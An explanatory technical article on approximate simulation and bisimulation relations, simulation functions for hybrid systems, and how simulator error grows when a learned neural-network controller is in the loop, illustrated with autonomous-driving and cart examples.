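# Approximate simulation relations and trust in simulators for validating learned controllers

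## What it means to trust a simulator

A simulator is a computer program that imitates a machine and its surroundings, so that engineers can study how the machine would behave without running it. Developers of self-driving cars, drones and robots do most of their testing this way. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it has driven over 200 million miles on real streets and tens of billions in simulation.

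Simulated driving is useful for finding faults, but using it to show that the real car is safe is harder. Control theory, the mathematics of how to steer machines, gives strict conditions for inferring safety from simulation. If every real behaviour stays within a known distance of some simulated behaviour, and every simulated behaviour stays more than that distance from danger, the real machine is safe.

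### What a simulator contains

A driving simulator needs models of the car's dynamics (how it moves when it brakes or steers), its sensors, and other road users. Most also let the tester change the map and the weather. The level of detail varies widely. The survey *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists one commercial product whose road surfaces include wet track, ice and mud. *R-CARLA* (2025), a simulator for autonomous racing, lets users swap dynamics models.

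The choice of vehicle model changes results. *DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for planning and control, cites a comparison with real driving data in which simplified models altered how the car followed its path at different margins to its acceleration limit. An emergency stop uses up most of that margin, so a model tuned on gentle driving may be least accurate during this critical manoeuvre.

Older simulators generate sensor data with conventional computer graphics, which according to *SimScale* (2025) leaves a significant gap to reality. Newer ones either generate it with video models or rebuild a recorded scene so that the simulated car can view it from new positions. Other road users may follow hand-written rules, follow scripts that limit them to behavior the script's author thought of, or come from generative models that produce plausible traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling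 and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that rules drive the background cars in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and that the background in Isaac Sim, a robotics simulator, follows a script.

The newest simulators learn much of this from data. The World Model that Waymo (2026) announced in February builds on a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind and generates camera images and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). The demonstrations include a tornado and an elephant. Engineers can change the road layout, the traffic signals, the behaviour of other road users or the weather, sometimes by typing a request.

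The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands, and it runs inside this artificial world. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. In the purest version, a single network turns raw pixels into steering commands. Waymo warns that it is hard to understand how such a network produces its outputs, and gives its own cars a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Testers have no rules to read, so they learn about the controller mostly by running it.

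### Why road tests cannot settle it

The obvious alternative is to drive the real car until its record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how long that would take. American drivers at the time killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a car fails with probability F in any given mile, the chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than F, a tester needs n large enough to push that chance down to 5%, so

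n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

If F is the human fatality rate, n is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the test would take longer if a death occurred. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the testers would have to observe 96 fatalities, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

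Some of this is now out of date. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence, and it is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's concession that injuries are common enough for a few million miles to give some information about their rate. Waymo reports that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

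Waymo accumulated those miles on public streets after judging the cars fit to drive there alone, and it pools them across software releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics. But *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that every update or retraining run can change how a system behaves, and that each needs fresh evidence of safety. A new release has no road record when somebody must decide whether to ship it, but simulation can supply a great many miles by then.

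### Closed loops, traces and reachable sets

A controller and its machine form a closed loop when each reacts to the other. For example, when the controller brakes, the car slows, which changes the camera image, and the controller responds to the new image. The simplest simulators break this loop by replaying recorded data. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Results can differ between the two settings. Researchers often score traffic models by how far the predicted paths lie from the recorded ones, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* reports mounting evidence that such scores correlate poorly with the quality of closed-loop simulation.

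Most of these machines are also hybrid systems, which evolve continuously within modes and jump between them. A drone in flight obeys one set of equations, but when it touches the ground its velocity changes almost at once and another set applies. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, describe such a system by a finite list of modes, a law of motion for each, the conditions under which a jump may happen, and the effect of the jump on the state. Their laws of motion are non-deterministic, meaning the model may continue in several ways from one state, so it can represent gusts, worn tyres and other effects the engineer cannot specify exactly. Jumps make it harder to compare a simulation with the real system, because a tiny difference can put the two in different modes. If the simulated drone clears a wall by a centimetre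 and the real one clips it, their motions diverge from then on.

A trace is the record of a system's observed outputs over time in one run. It leaves out internal states that no instrument measures, such as the temperature of a tyre. The reachable set at time t contains every output that occurs at t in some possible trace. A safety property specifies a set of unsafe outputs for each moment, and the system is safe if its reachable set shares no outputs with the unsafe set at any moment.

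Many requirements are more complicated than "never enter this region". Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements, such as "the gap is at least 1 m", compare a signal with a threshold. Engineers combine these statements using "and", "or" and "not", and specify timing with operators such as "always between a and b seconds", "eventually between a and b seconds" and "this until that".

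The logic gives each trace a robustness value as well as a yes or no. This value measures how far the trace is from breaking the rule or, if negative, from keeping it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes how to compute it. For "v is at least ε", the value is v − ε. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" works like a long chain of "and", so it takes the minimum over the whole interval. Under the rule "the gap is always at least 1 m", a run whose narrowest gap is 1.2 m has robustness 0.2, and a run whose gap narrows to 0.9 m has robustness −0.1.

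A value above zero guarantees that the trace satisfies the rule, and a value below zero that it violates it, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states. The size is what makes the number useful here. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines a trace's degree of robustness as how much one can perturb the trace before the verdict changes, and notes that the value from the recipe never overstates it. A simulator's error is a perturbation of just this kind. Shift every signal by at most δ and each comparison with a threshold moves by at most δ; taking minimums and maximums cannot enlarge the shift. So a simulated trace with robustness above δ vouches for every real trace within δ of it. (This works directly when the rule and the error are both in metres. A rule that mixes metres with metres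 per second needs a common scale first, and the choice of scale changes the number.)

### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument from simulator to reality can now go in full. Take any run of the real machine.

1. Discrepancy premise: real behaviour stays within δ of simulated behaviour. The real run therefore has a matching run in the simulator, and the outputs of the two never differ by more than δ from start to finish. This δ is the discrepancy bound.
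2. Coverage premise: the simulated tests include every behaviour that matters. So the matching run, or one that stands in for it, was among those that the testers examined and found to be clear of danger.
3. Observation premise: the compared outputs include everything that can cause harm.

The safety margin is the distance between the worst simulated behaviour and the unsafe region. If all three premises hold and the margin is larger than δ, the real machine never enters the unsafe region.

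Suppose that in simulation a car always stops at least 1.2 m from a pedestrian, and that the compared output is the gap between them. If the discrepancy bound is 0.5 m, the real gap can be at most 0.5 m smaller than the simulated one, so it is at least 0.7 m. If the bound is 1.5 m, the same subtraction gives −0.3 m, so the simulation cannot rule out a collision. The real car may still be safe, but running more tests with the same bound would not establish that.

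Even in the good case, testers can claim less about the real car than about the simulated one. In simulation, the car always stayed at least 1 m away. With a bound of 0.5 m, testers can claim only that the real car always stays at least 0.7 m away. Roehm and colleagues consider this a general drawback of approximate comparisons, because the property changes when it is transferred from the model to the machine.

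Each of the three premises can fail while the other two hold. Coverage fails if the simulator can produce a child running out from behind a van but nobody ran that test. The discrepancy premise fails if the simulator doesn't model wet leaves and the real car slides 2 m further than any simulated one. The third premise fails if the comparison uses the wrong quantity. For example, every measured gap in front of the car might agree with the simulator to within 0.5 m, and the car might stop 0.7 m short of the pedestrian, but only by braking so hard that a cyclist runs into it from behind.

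Public claims about simulation tend to address these premises only indirectly. A count of simulated miles is at most weak evidence of coverage. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that manufacturers who cite such counts should explain how the miles correspond to real conditions and which situations they covered. There are so many possible scenarios that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence even over a very large mileage, and severe hazards may be too rare in ordinary traffic to appear in proportion to their importance.

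*R-CARLA* reports that its dynamics model reduces the gap to reality by 42% compared with the system it builds on, and that its track maps and sensor simulation reduce it by 81%. Those are real improvements, but a percentage reduction cannot be compared with a margin of 1.2 m. That comparison requires the worst-case remaining error in metres.

### Which way the argument runs

The simulator must reproduce every possible behaviour of the real machine to within δ. It may also include behaviours that no real machine would show, and the only drawback is false alarms.

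Roehm and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a series of models whose reachable sets shrink. The largest set contains everything the real system can do but overlaps the unsafe region, so the model can't be used to verify safety. The smallest is far from the unsafe region, so verification succeeds, but it leaves out some real behaviours, so the result doesn't show that the real system is safe. The best model has the smallest reachable set that still contains all the real system's behaviours. Control theorists also use the approximate simulation relation, a stricter condition that matches the model to the system state by state, but Roehm and colleagues point out that relations between states are of no use for a real machine unless one can measure all of its states.

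Validating a controller in simulation requires the real behaviours to lie among the simulated ones. It is easy to get this backwards, because realism feels like the right test. An expert who watches a thousand simulated runs and finds every one convincing has checked only that the simulated behaviours lie among the real ones. The simulator could still omit a fatal run, and some real accidents have followed from a hazard that the simulator or model left out.

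Waymo calls its World Model "hyper-realistic", which taken alone is a claim in the less useful direction. Much of the announcement, though, is about the model's ability to produce situations that the fleet has never directly observed. That should help with coverage, perhaps a good deal. It does little to support the discrepancy premise, because there is no fleet recording of those situations to compare with the simulated run.

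The 0.5 m bound in the stopping example was an assumption. In practice, someone has to prove such a bound, measure it, or estimate it from samples, and it has to hold for a controller that reacts to every error the simulator makes. The value of a simulated mile depends on how much of today's evidence for learned controllers rests on such a bound and how much rests only on the simulator's resemblance to the world.

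## Approximate simulation relations in hybrid systems

Engineers who have equations for both systems can prove a bound on the discrepancy between them without running either one. The method comes from computer science, where researchers wanted to check a small model of a program and know that the result held for the full program. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) extended it to systems that change continuously, and *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2007) extended it to systems that also jump between modes.

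### Exact simulation and bisimulation

The method first describes both systems as transition systems. A transition system has a set of states, some of them starting states; a set of labelled moves between states; and a rule that assigns an output to each state. For a continuous machine, the label on a move is its duration, so "roll for 0.2 seconds" is a move. A jump between modes takes no time and has its own label. Below, T₁ is the real machine and T₂ is the simulator.

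A simulation relation is a set of pairs (q₁, q₂), where q₁ is a state of the machine and q₂ is a state of the simulator. The two states in a pair must have the same output. For every move the machine can make from q₁, the simulator must have a move from q₂ with the same label, such that the two resulting states also form a pair in the set. If every starting state of the machine is paired with a starting state of the simulator, then the simulator, T₂, simulates the machine, T₁. The set is a bisimulation if the machine can also match every move of the simulator in the same way.

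This condition is stricter than requiring a matching trace for every real trace. Suppose a real car drives straight for a second and then swerves either left or right, while in the simulator a coin toss at the start decides the direction. Both systems have the same two traces, but no simulation relation exists, because the simulated car's direction is already fixed during that first second and it can match only one of the real car's two possible moves. Girard and Pappas use the stricter condition because it is easier to check. For systems with finitely many states, checking it takes polynomial time, whereas comparing two sets of traces takes much more computation. For most infinite systems, comparing traces is infeasible. If both systems are deterministic, the two conditions are equivalent.

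Requiring equal outputs makes sense for a program that prints whole numbers, but not for a machine whose outputs are real numbers from noisy instruments. If the real car is moving at 10.00 m/s and the simulated one at 10.01 m/s, they fail the requirement, however close the two cars stay afterwards. The requirement also limits how far engineers can simplify a model, since the simplified model may need extra variables just to account for small errors.

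### Allowing a fixed error

Girard and Pappas therefore replace "equal" with "close". A δ-approximate simulation relation of T₁ by T₂ is a set of pairs such that, for every pair (q₁, q₂) in it,

1. the outputs of q₁ and q₂ are at most δ apart, and
2. for every move from q₁ to some q₁′, there is a move with the same label from q₂ to some q₂′ such that (q₁′, q₂′) is also in the set.

If every starting state of the machine has a partner, the simulator approximately simulates the machine with precision δ. Setting δ to zero gives the exact relation again.

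The bound holds for the whole run, by induction. The starting state of any run of the real machine is paired with a simulator state, so the outputs start at most δ apart. If the two states still form a pair after i moves, then whatever move the machine makes next, the simulator has a matching one that leads to a new pair, and the outputs of every pair are at most δ apart. So the simulator has a run with the same timing that stays within δ of the real run throughout, which is the discrepancy premise.

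Safety then carries over as before. If the simulator can't reach the unsafe set enlarged by δ on every side, the machine can't reach the original unsafe set. The error reduces the safety margin by δ once, rather than at every step.

The theorem guarantees that a matching simulated run exists but doesn't identify it, so the coverage premise must be established separately. Girard and colleagues do this by computing the simulator's entire reachable set, which covers much more than ten thousand runs would.

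Precisions also add up along a chain. If a detailed simulator approximately simulates the machine with precision 0.3, and a simple model approximately simulates the detailed simulator with precision 0.1, then the simple model approximately simulates the machine with precision 0.4.

### Simulation functions

Nobody can list the pairs one by one when the states are real numbers, so Girard and Pappas describe them with a function V(x₁, x₂) of both states. Suppose the machine's state changes at the rate f₁(x₁, u₁) and the simulator's at the rate f₂(x₂, u₂), and that their outputs are g₁(x₁) and g₂(x₂). The inputs u₁ and u₂ represent whatever the equations leave open, such as wind. V is a simulation function if it satisfies two inequalities. The first is

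V(x₁, x₂) ≥ ‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖,

so V is never smaller than the distance between the outputs. The second is that for every u₁ there is some u₂ with

∇V(x₁, x₂) · (f₁(x₁, u₁), f₂(x₂, u₂)) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes when both systems run together. So whatever happens to the machine, the simulator can continue in a way that keeps V from increasing. If V starts at or below δ, it stays there, and the distance between the outputs also stays at or below δ. The pairs with V ≤ δ therefore form a δ-approximate simulation relation. δ is the largest value of V over all the machine's starting states when each is paired with the simulator starting state that makes V smallest.

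A simulation function is similar to a Lyapunov function, which control engineers have long used to prove that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function depends on the state of one system and, rather like stored energy, doesn't increase as the system runs, so the system stays near its resting point. A simulation function depends on the states of two systems and limits the difference between their outputs, even though both systems may move far from where they started.

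Girard and colleagues point out another difference between simulation functions and robust control Lyapunov functions, which engineers use when a control input has to counter a disturbance. If u₁ is the disturbance and u₂ the control, a robust control Lyapunov function needs a single u₂ that works against every u₁. A simulation function requires less because it lets u₂ depend on u₁. This is enough here because the matching run only has to exist, and nobody has to find it while the machine is moving.

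### A cart with an unmodelled drift

Take a cart whose position in metres obeys

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + u + d,

where u is the command and d is a drift of at most 0.3 m/s in either direction. The simulator leaves out the drift:

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + u.

Both start from the same position and receive the same commands. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of the error e = x₁ − x₂:

de/dt = −2e + d.

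The command has dropped out. The drift can increase the error by at most 0.3 m/s, while the other term reduces it at twice its current size. The two balance when the error is 0.3/2 = 0.15 m, which suggests the function

V(x₁, x₂) = max(|x₁ − x₂|, 0.15).

V is never smaller than the distance between the outputs. For the second inequality, V is constant while |e| is below 0.15. Once |e| reaches 0.15, it changes at a rate of at most −2|e| + 0.3, which is zero or negative, so V never increases. V starts at 0.15 because the carts start together, so δ = 0.15. If the simulated cart never comes within 0.2 m of a wall, the real one never comes within 0.05 m.

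The distance |x₁ − x₂| would not have worked as V, because it starts at zero and the drift immediately makes it grow. No δ smaller than 0.15 would work either, because under a constant drift of 0.3 m/s the error after t seconds is 0.15(1 − exp(−2t)), which approaches 0.15 as t grows.

*A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions* (Girard, 2007) gives a general formula that agrees with this. If V shrinks at rate λ, and a mismatch between the inputs adds at most γ times its size, then the lasting error is at most γ/λ times the largest mismatch. For the cart, λ is 2, γ is 1 and the mismatch is 0.3, so the lasting error is at most 0.15. Unequal starting positions would add an error that fades as exp(−λt).

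Girard and Pappas's earlier paper, *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, gives a similar example. The real system obeys dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁, with u₁ anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model leaves u₁ out. The function is max(|x₁ − x₂|, 1), so the precision is 1. A model that assumed a constant input of 0.5 would reduce this to 0.5, because its input would differ from u₁ by at most 0.5.

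Both examples depend on the minus sign in front of x, which makes errors shrink over time. With a plus sign, errors would grow exponentially and no finite δ would exist. The cart calculation also assumes that both carts receive the same commands, which is no longer true once a controller reacts to each cart's position.

### Four conditions for jumps

For hybrid systems, Girard and colleagues call the region where the state may be during a mode its invariant, the region from which a jump may happen its guard, and the jump's effect on the state its reset. They assume that the machine and the simulator have the same modes and the same possible jumps. They take a simulation function for each mode and look for a positive number β for each mode, to serve as the limit on V while both systems are in it. Call a simulator state "close" to a machine state if V is at most the β of their mode. The proof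 then needs four conditions:

1. Invariants: wherever the machine may remain in a mode, the simulator may remain in it from every close state.
2. Guards: wherever the machine may jump, the simulator may make the same jump from every close state.
3. Resets: if the two states are close before a jump, then wherever the machine lands, the simulator can land close to it, by the β of the new mode.
4. Initial states: every starting state of the machine has a close starting state of the simulator in the same mode.

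The discrepancy bound δ is the largest of the βs.

The conditions on invariants and guards rule out most ordinary simulators. Suppose the real cart turns on its brake exactly at x = 5, and β is 0.15. The simulator must then be able to turn on the brake anywhere between 4.85 and 5.15, and to leave it off until 5.15. An ordinary simulator turns on the brake when its own cart reaches 5, so it doesn't satisfy the guard condition. One that does can brake at any point in that range, and anyone analysing it has to consider every possibility.

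Resets are a problem because they can increase the error instantly. Suppose a jump triples x. An error of 0.15 before the jump becomes 0.45 after it, so the new mode needs a β of at least 0.45. If the cart never goes back to the old mode, δ is 0.45. But if another jump leads back and leaves x unchanged, the old mode's β must be at least as large as the new one's, which must be at least three times the old one's. No positive values of β satisfy both requirements. Staying in each mode long enough for the error to almost vanish doesn't help, because the theorem uses only the fact that V doesn't increase within a mode.

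Girard and colleagues identify three classes of system for which suitable βs can be found. If the modes never form a cycle, the βs can be worked out in order, starting from the first mode. If the landing state doesn't depend on the state before the jump, old errors disappear at each jump and each β can be worked out separately. If no reset increases V, a single β works for every mode.

The output includes the mode, and Girard and colleagues set the distance between outputs in different modes to infinity. This makes sense partly because different modes may have different numbers of continuous outputs, which cannot be subtracted from each other, and partly because a small distance between positions would be misleading, as with the two drones at the wall. Any finite δ therefore guarantees that the machine and the simulator are always in the same mode. If the simulator lacks a mode the machine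 can enter, such as a locked wheel, no finite δ exists.

This rule penalizes small timing errors heavily. If the simulated drone lands ten milliseconds after the real one, the distance is infinite for those ten milliseconds. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP*, use a relation with two tolerances, one for outputs and one for time, so that matching moves may differ slightly in duration. Their safety theorem still guarantees that every reachable output of one system lies within the output tolerance of a reachable output of the other. This is enough for avoiding a wall, but not a pedestrian, who may step into the road between the times at which the two systems reach those outputs.

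### A robot with six modes

Girard and colleagues apply their theorem to a robot moving in a plane. A continuous controller receives a desired velocity v and computes the acceleration. A hybrid controller above it has six modes and selects v from six velocities, all of magnitude 0.2. In each mode the system is linear and has six dimensions, two each for the robot's position y₁, its velocity ẏ₁ and the continuous controller's internal state w. The simple model ignores inertia, so the robot moves at exactly the desired velocity and dy₂/dt = v.

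The simulation function is the same in every mode:

V = max(√(‖y₁ − w‖² + 100‖y₁ − w + 2ẏ₁‖²), 0.4) + ‖w − y₂‖.

V works much as it did for the cart. The internal state w moves at velocity v, as the simple model does, so the last term stays constant. The square root shrinks at half its own size, while the desired velocity can add at most 0.2 to its rate of change, so the two effects balance when the square root is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The robot starts at rest with w equal to its position, so V starts at 0.4. Jumps change the desired velocity but not the state, so one β works for all six modes, and the precision is 0.4. Girard and colleagues then enlarged the simple model's invariants and guards to satisfy the remaining conditions.

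The algorithm for computing the reachable set did not terminate on the full model and had to be stopped. The reachable set of the simple model could be computed exactly, and enlarging it by 0.4 was enough to prove that the robot stays forever in a ring around the origin. Test runs could not have shown this, because each one ends after a finite time.

### What bisimulation adds

One-way simulation is enough to prove safety. The reverse direction is useful when the simulator finds a problem, because it can show that the real system has the problem too. Suppose δ is 0.5 m and a simulated car stops 0.8 m beyond a line it must not cross. With a one-way relation, this could be a false alarm. With a bisimulation, some real run must stay within 0.5 m of the simulated one, so the real car can overshoot the line by at least 0.3 m.

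The two directions can have different precisions, and *S³* (2026), a paper on simplified models of dynamical systems, defines a precision for each. In the cart example, the simulator matches the real cart only to within 0.15 m, but the real cart can match the simulator exactly because its drift can be zero.

The reverse direction also matters when designing controllers on a simplified model. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) distinguish sound models from complete ones. If a designer finds a controller that works on a sound model, a working controller exists for the original system, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. With a complete model, failure is informative too. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) uses the two-way relation to estimate how far a controller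 designed on the model is from the most permissive controller, which rules out as little as possible.

Ordinary approximate bisimulation treats commands and disturbances alike, which Pola and Tabuada (2007) identify as a problem for controller design in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*. A matching move may depend on a particular gust of wind, so a strategy designed on the model may fail on the original system when the wind is different. Their alternating version requires a command that works whatever the disturbance. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends the ordinary relations for verification and the alternating ones for design. Checking a finished controller is verification, so the ordinary one-way relation is the relevant one here.

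### How to find a simulation function

For linear systems, a computer can do most of the work. Put both states into one vector x, so that dx/dt = Ax and the difference between the outputs is Cx, and look for V of the form √(xᵀMx), where M is a symmetric matrix. The two inequalities become

M ≥ CᵀC and AᵀM + MA ≤ 0,

where M ≥ CᵀC means that M − CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues. These are linear matrix inequalities, which standard solvers handle efficiently. If there are bounded disturbances, Girard and Pappas use max(α, √(xᵀMx)) instead, and change the second inequality to AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0, so that errors shrink at rate λ. The number α covers the error that never dies away, like the 0.15 for the cart.

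They prove that such a function always exists if both linear systems are stable and their inputs are bounded, so any two such systems are approximately bisimilar with some precision δ. Calling a simulator "approximately bisimilar" without giving δ is therefore nearly worthless, because δ could be a kilometre. For systems with unstable parts, their method requires those parts to match exactly.

If a system's equations are polynomials, V can be the square root of a polynomial. The inequalities then require certain polynomials never to be negative. Checking this is hard in general, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Solvers can search for such sums automatically. A typical neural network is neither linear nor polynomial, so neither method applies directly to a learned controller.

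Girard and Pappas showed how much time these methods can save on a linear system with 100 dimensions. Computing its reachable set took 51 seconds on a computer of the time. A six-dimensional approximation took less than a second, including the time to find δ, but δ was too large to prove the system safe. A ten-dimensional approximation took about four seconds and was accurate enough. The six-dimensional one might have been enough if the system had stayed further from the unsafe states.

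Treating a large system as connected parts can also help. Girard shows how to build a function for the whole from functions for two parts, provided that γ₁γ₂ is less than λ₁λ₂. Roughly, each part has to get rid of errors faster than the other part feeds them back. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a newer algorithm that groups sampled states with similar dynamics, then uses a solver to look for a suitable tolerance for each group.

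### From two models to a real machine

T₁ has stood for the real machine throughout, but in the examples it was always a set of equations. Girard and his colleagues built the theory to replace a complicated known model with a simpler known one, and their robot was a six-dimensional linear system. Applying the theory to a physical robot is a further step, because the second inequality involves the machine's true law of motion, f₁, at every state and under every disturbance, and nobody knows that law for a car on a wet road. Samari and colleagues, including Girard, write in their survey that constructing a simplified model "ultimately hinges on precise knowledge of the underlying dynamics", and that accurate models are often unavailable in practice or too complex to be useful.

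Some recent work on the gap between simulation and reality still compares two computer models. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to bound the gap between a mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator, with a guarantee that also covers states outside the training data. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do something similar for simulators with random behaviour and describe it as a step toward bridging the gap to reality, which seems fair. Precisions add along a chain, so a developer needs both the bound between the model and the simulator and the distance from the simulator to the machine. That distance could be large even if the model and the simulator matched exactly.

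The pairs are also harder to check on a physical machine. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) rank three ways of relating a model to a real system. The weakest requires every real output to lie in the model's reachable set at that moment. A stronger one requires the model to reproduce whole output traces. The strongest, which they call simulation conformance, requires the model to reproduce the states as well, so it needs the full state measurements that Roehm and colleagues warned about. This requirement may not matter much for safety, since the safety argument needs only the outputs to stay close. Later work on testing real machines mostly uses the weaker relations.

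The cart's bound of 0.15 m depends entirely on the assumption that the drift never exceeds 0.3 m/s. This is true of the model by definition, but whether it is true of a real cart depends on the floor, the wheels and the weather, which algebra can't settle. The algebra does make the assumption easier to test, because engineers can look for the largest drift over short stretches of driving instead of finding a matching simulated run for every possible journey.

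## How simulator error grows when a learned controller is in the loop

The cart's bound of 0.15 m assumed that the real and simulated carts receive the same commands. With a controller in the loop, a real cart that is a centimetre away from the simulated one gets a different command, which can either reduce or increase the error.

JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* uses a textbook example of three systems, each with a command u and an output y. The first obeys dy/dt = −y + 100u. The second is the same, except that the command first passes through two lags of 0.025 s each. The third obeys dy/dt = +y + 100u. With u fixed at 1, the outputs of the first two climb towards 100 and never differ by more than 5, while the output of the third grows without limit.

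When the controller sets u = r − y, where r is the target, the first system becomes dy/dt = −101y + 100r and settles close to the target. The third becomes dy/dt = −99y + 100r and does nearly the same. The second oscillates about seven times a second, and the oscillations double in size roughly every half second. An engineer who used the first system as a simulator for the second, and compared them under fixed commands, would find an error of at most 5% and approve a controller that makes the second system unstable. In *Unstable Systems and Feedback*, Zames and El-Sakkary (1981) introduced the gap metric, a different measure of distance between systems, and showed that feedback can tolerate exactly those modelling errors that are small in this metric.

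Timing can also change whether a neural-network controller passes verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between tools that verify such controllers. In one benchmark, a pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s. Three tools prove this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 s and holds it in between. A fourth, immrax, models the command as changing continuously and finds a run that breaks the rule. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a version that replaces the continuous motion with a sequence of short straight steps, as many simple simulators do, and the rule fails there too. All three versions start from the same equations of motion.

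The controller determines which states the machine visits. Suppose engineers fitted a tyre model to data from gentle bends. If the real car runs slightly wide, the controller turns the wheel further, which brings the tyres closer to their limit of grip. The model is less accurate there, so the car may run wider still. Engineers can learn little about this feedback from the error they measured on gentle bends.

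### The growth bound

Let f(x) be the rate at which the simulated state x changes with the controller in the loop. The real state changes at the rate f(x) plus an error of size at most g. The remaining ingredient is the Lipschitz constant L of the closed loop, a number such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for any two states x and y. It limits how differently the loop can behave at two nearby states.

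Let r be the distance between the real state and the simulated one. It can grow for two reasons: the loop behaves differently at the two states, which adds at most Lr to the rate, and the model is wrong, which adds at most g. So

dr/dt ≤ Lr + g.

If the two start together, the worst case after a time T is

r(T) = (g/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, gives the general theorem, in which a difference r₀ between the starting states adds r₀e^(LT).

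For a model error g of 0.05 m/s and a run time T of 5 s, the bound is 1.1 m when L = 0.5 per second and about 550 m when L = 2 per second. A car at 15 m/s covers only 75 m in that time, so the second bound is too loose to be useful. But no formula using only g, L and T can give a tighter bound, because the system dx/dt = 2x + 0.05 does drift 550 m from its model dx/dt = 2x.

The bound is often far too pessimistic because L ignores direction. The simulated cart, with its −2x, has L = 2, and so would an unstable cart with +2x. For the cart's drift of 0.3 m/s, the formula gives 3.3 km after 5 s, when the true limit is 0.15 m. A better quantity is the fastest rate at which two nearby runs can separate, which is negative if they always approach each other. A loop contracts at rate c if the distance between any two of its runs shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). The bound then becomes

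r(T) ≤ (g/c)(1 − e^(−cT)).

With c = 0.5 and the same 0.05 m/s, this gives 0.09 m after 5 s and never more than 0.1 m, however long the run lasts. The distance between states then works much like the simulation functions in the previous section.

Simulators that advance in steps have the same problem. If the per-step gap is at most Δ, and one step can multiply the difference between two states by at most K, then *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error after n steps by Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). For a gap of 1 cm and 50 steps, the bound is 10 cm if K = 0.9, 50 cm if K = 1 and 11.6 m if K = 1.1. K can be the constant of either the model or the real system, whichever is smaller. Engineers can examine the simulator and the controller as closely as they like, so they need the real machine only to find Δ (or g).

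Measurements of simulator error have to cover the states the controller visits. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) sample states and commands on real robots to find a bound on the per-step gap between simulator and robot that holds with a chosen probability. They then add disturbances of that size at every simulated step. The probability applies to only one step, starting from a state and command drawn from the sampling distribution. If steps were independent, a 99% guarantee per step would leave only about a 60% chance that the bound holds for 50 steps in a row. The controller may also visit states in different proportions from those sampled.

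### What a neural network does to the bound

The closed-loop constant is at most A + BK, where A measures how sharply the machine's motion depends on its state, B measures how sharply it depends on the command, and K is now the Lipschitz constant of the controller. For a typical network, the product of each layer's largest stretch is a valid K. Five layers that each stretch differences by up to 3 give K = 243. This is usually an overestimate, but the growth bound was already useless at L = 2.

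Some tasks require a controller to respond sharply to small differences in state. Suppose a network steers left around an obstacle if the car is left of centre and right otherwise. Two cars that start a centimetre apart on either side of centre will end up metres apart. A smooth network can only approximate this choice by changing its output very steeply near the boundary, so the boundary acts like a switch between modes even though it isn't listed as one. The closed loop can't contract everywhere, and it shouldn't, because a path between the two choices would hit the obstacle.

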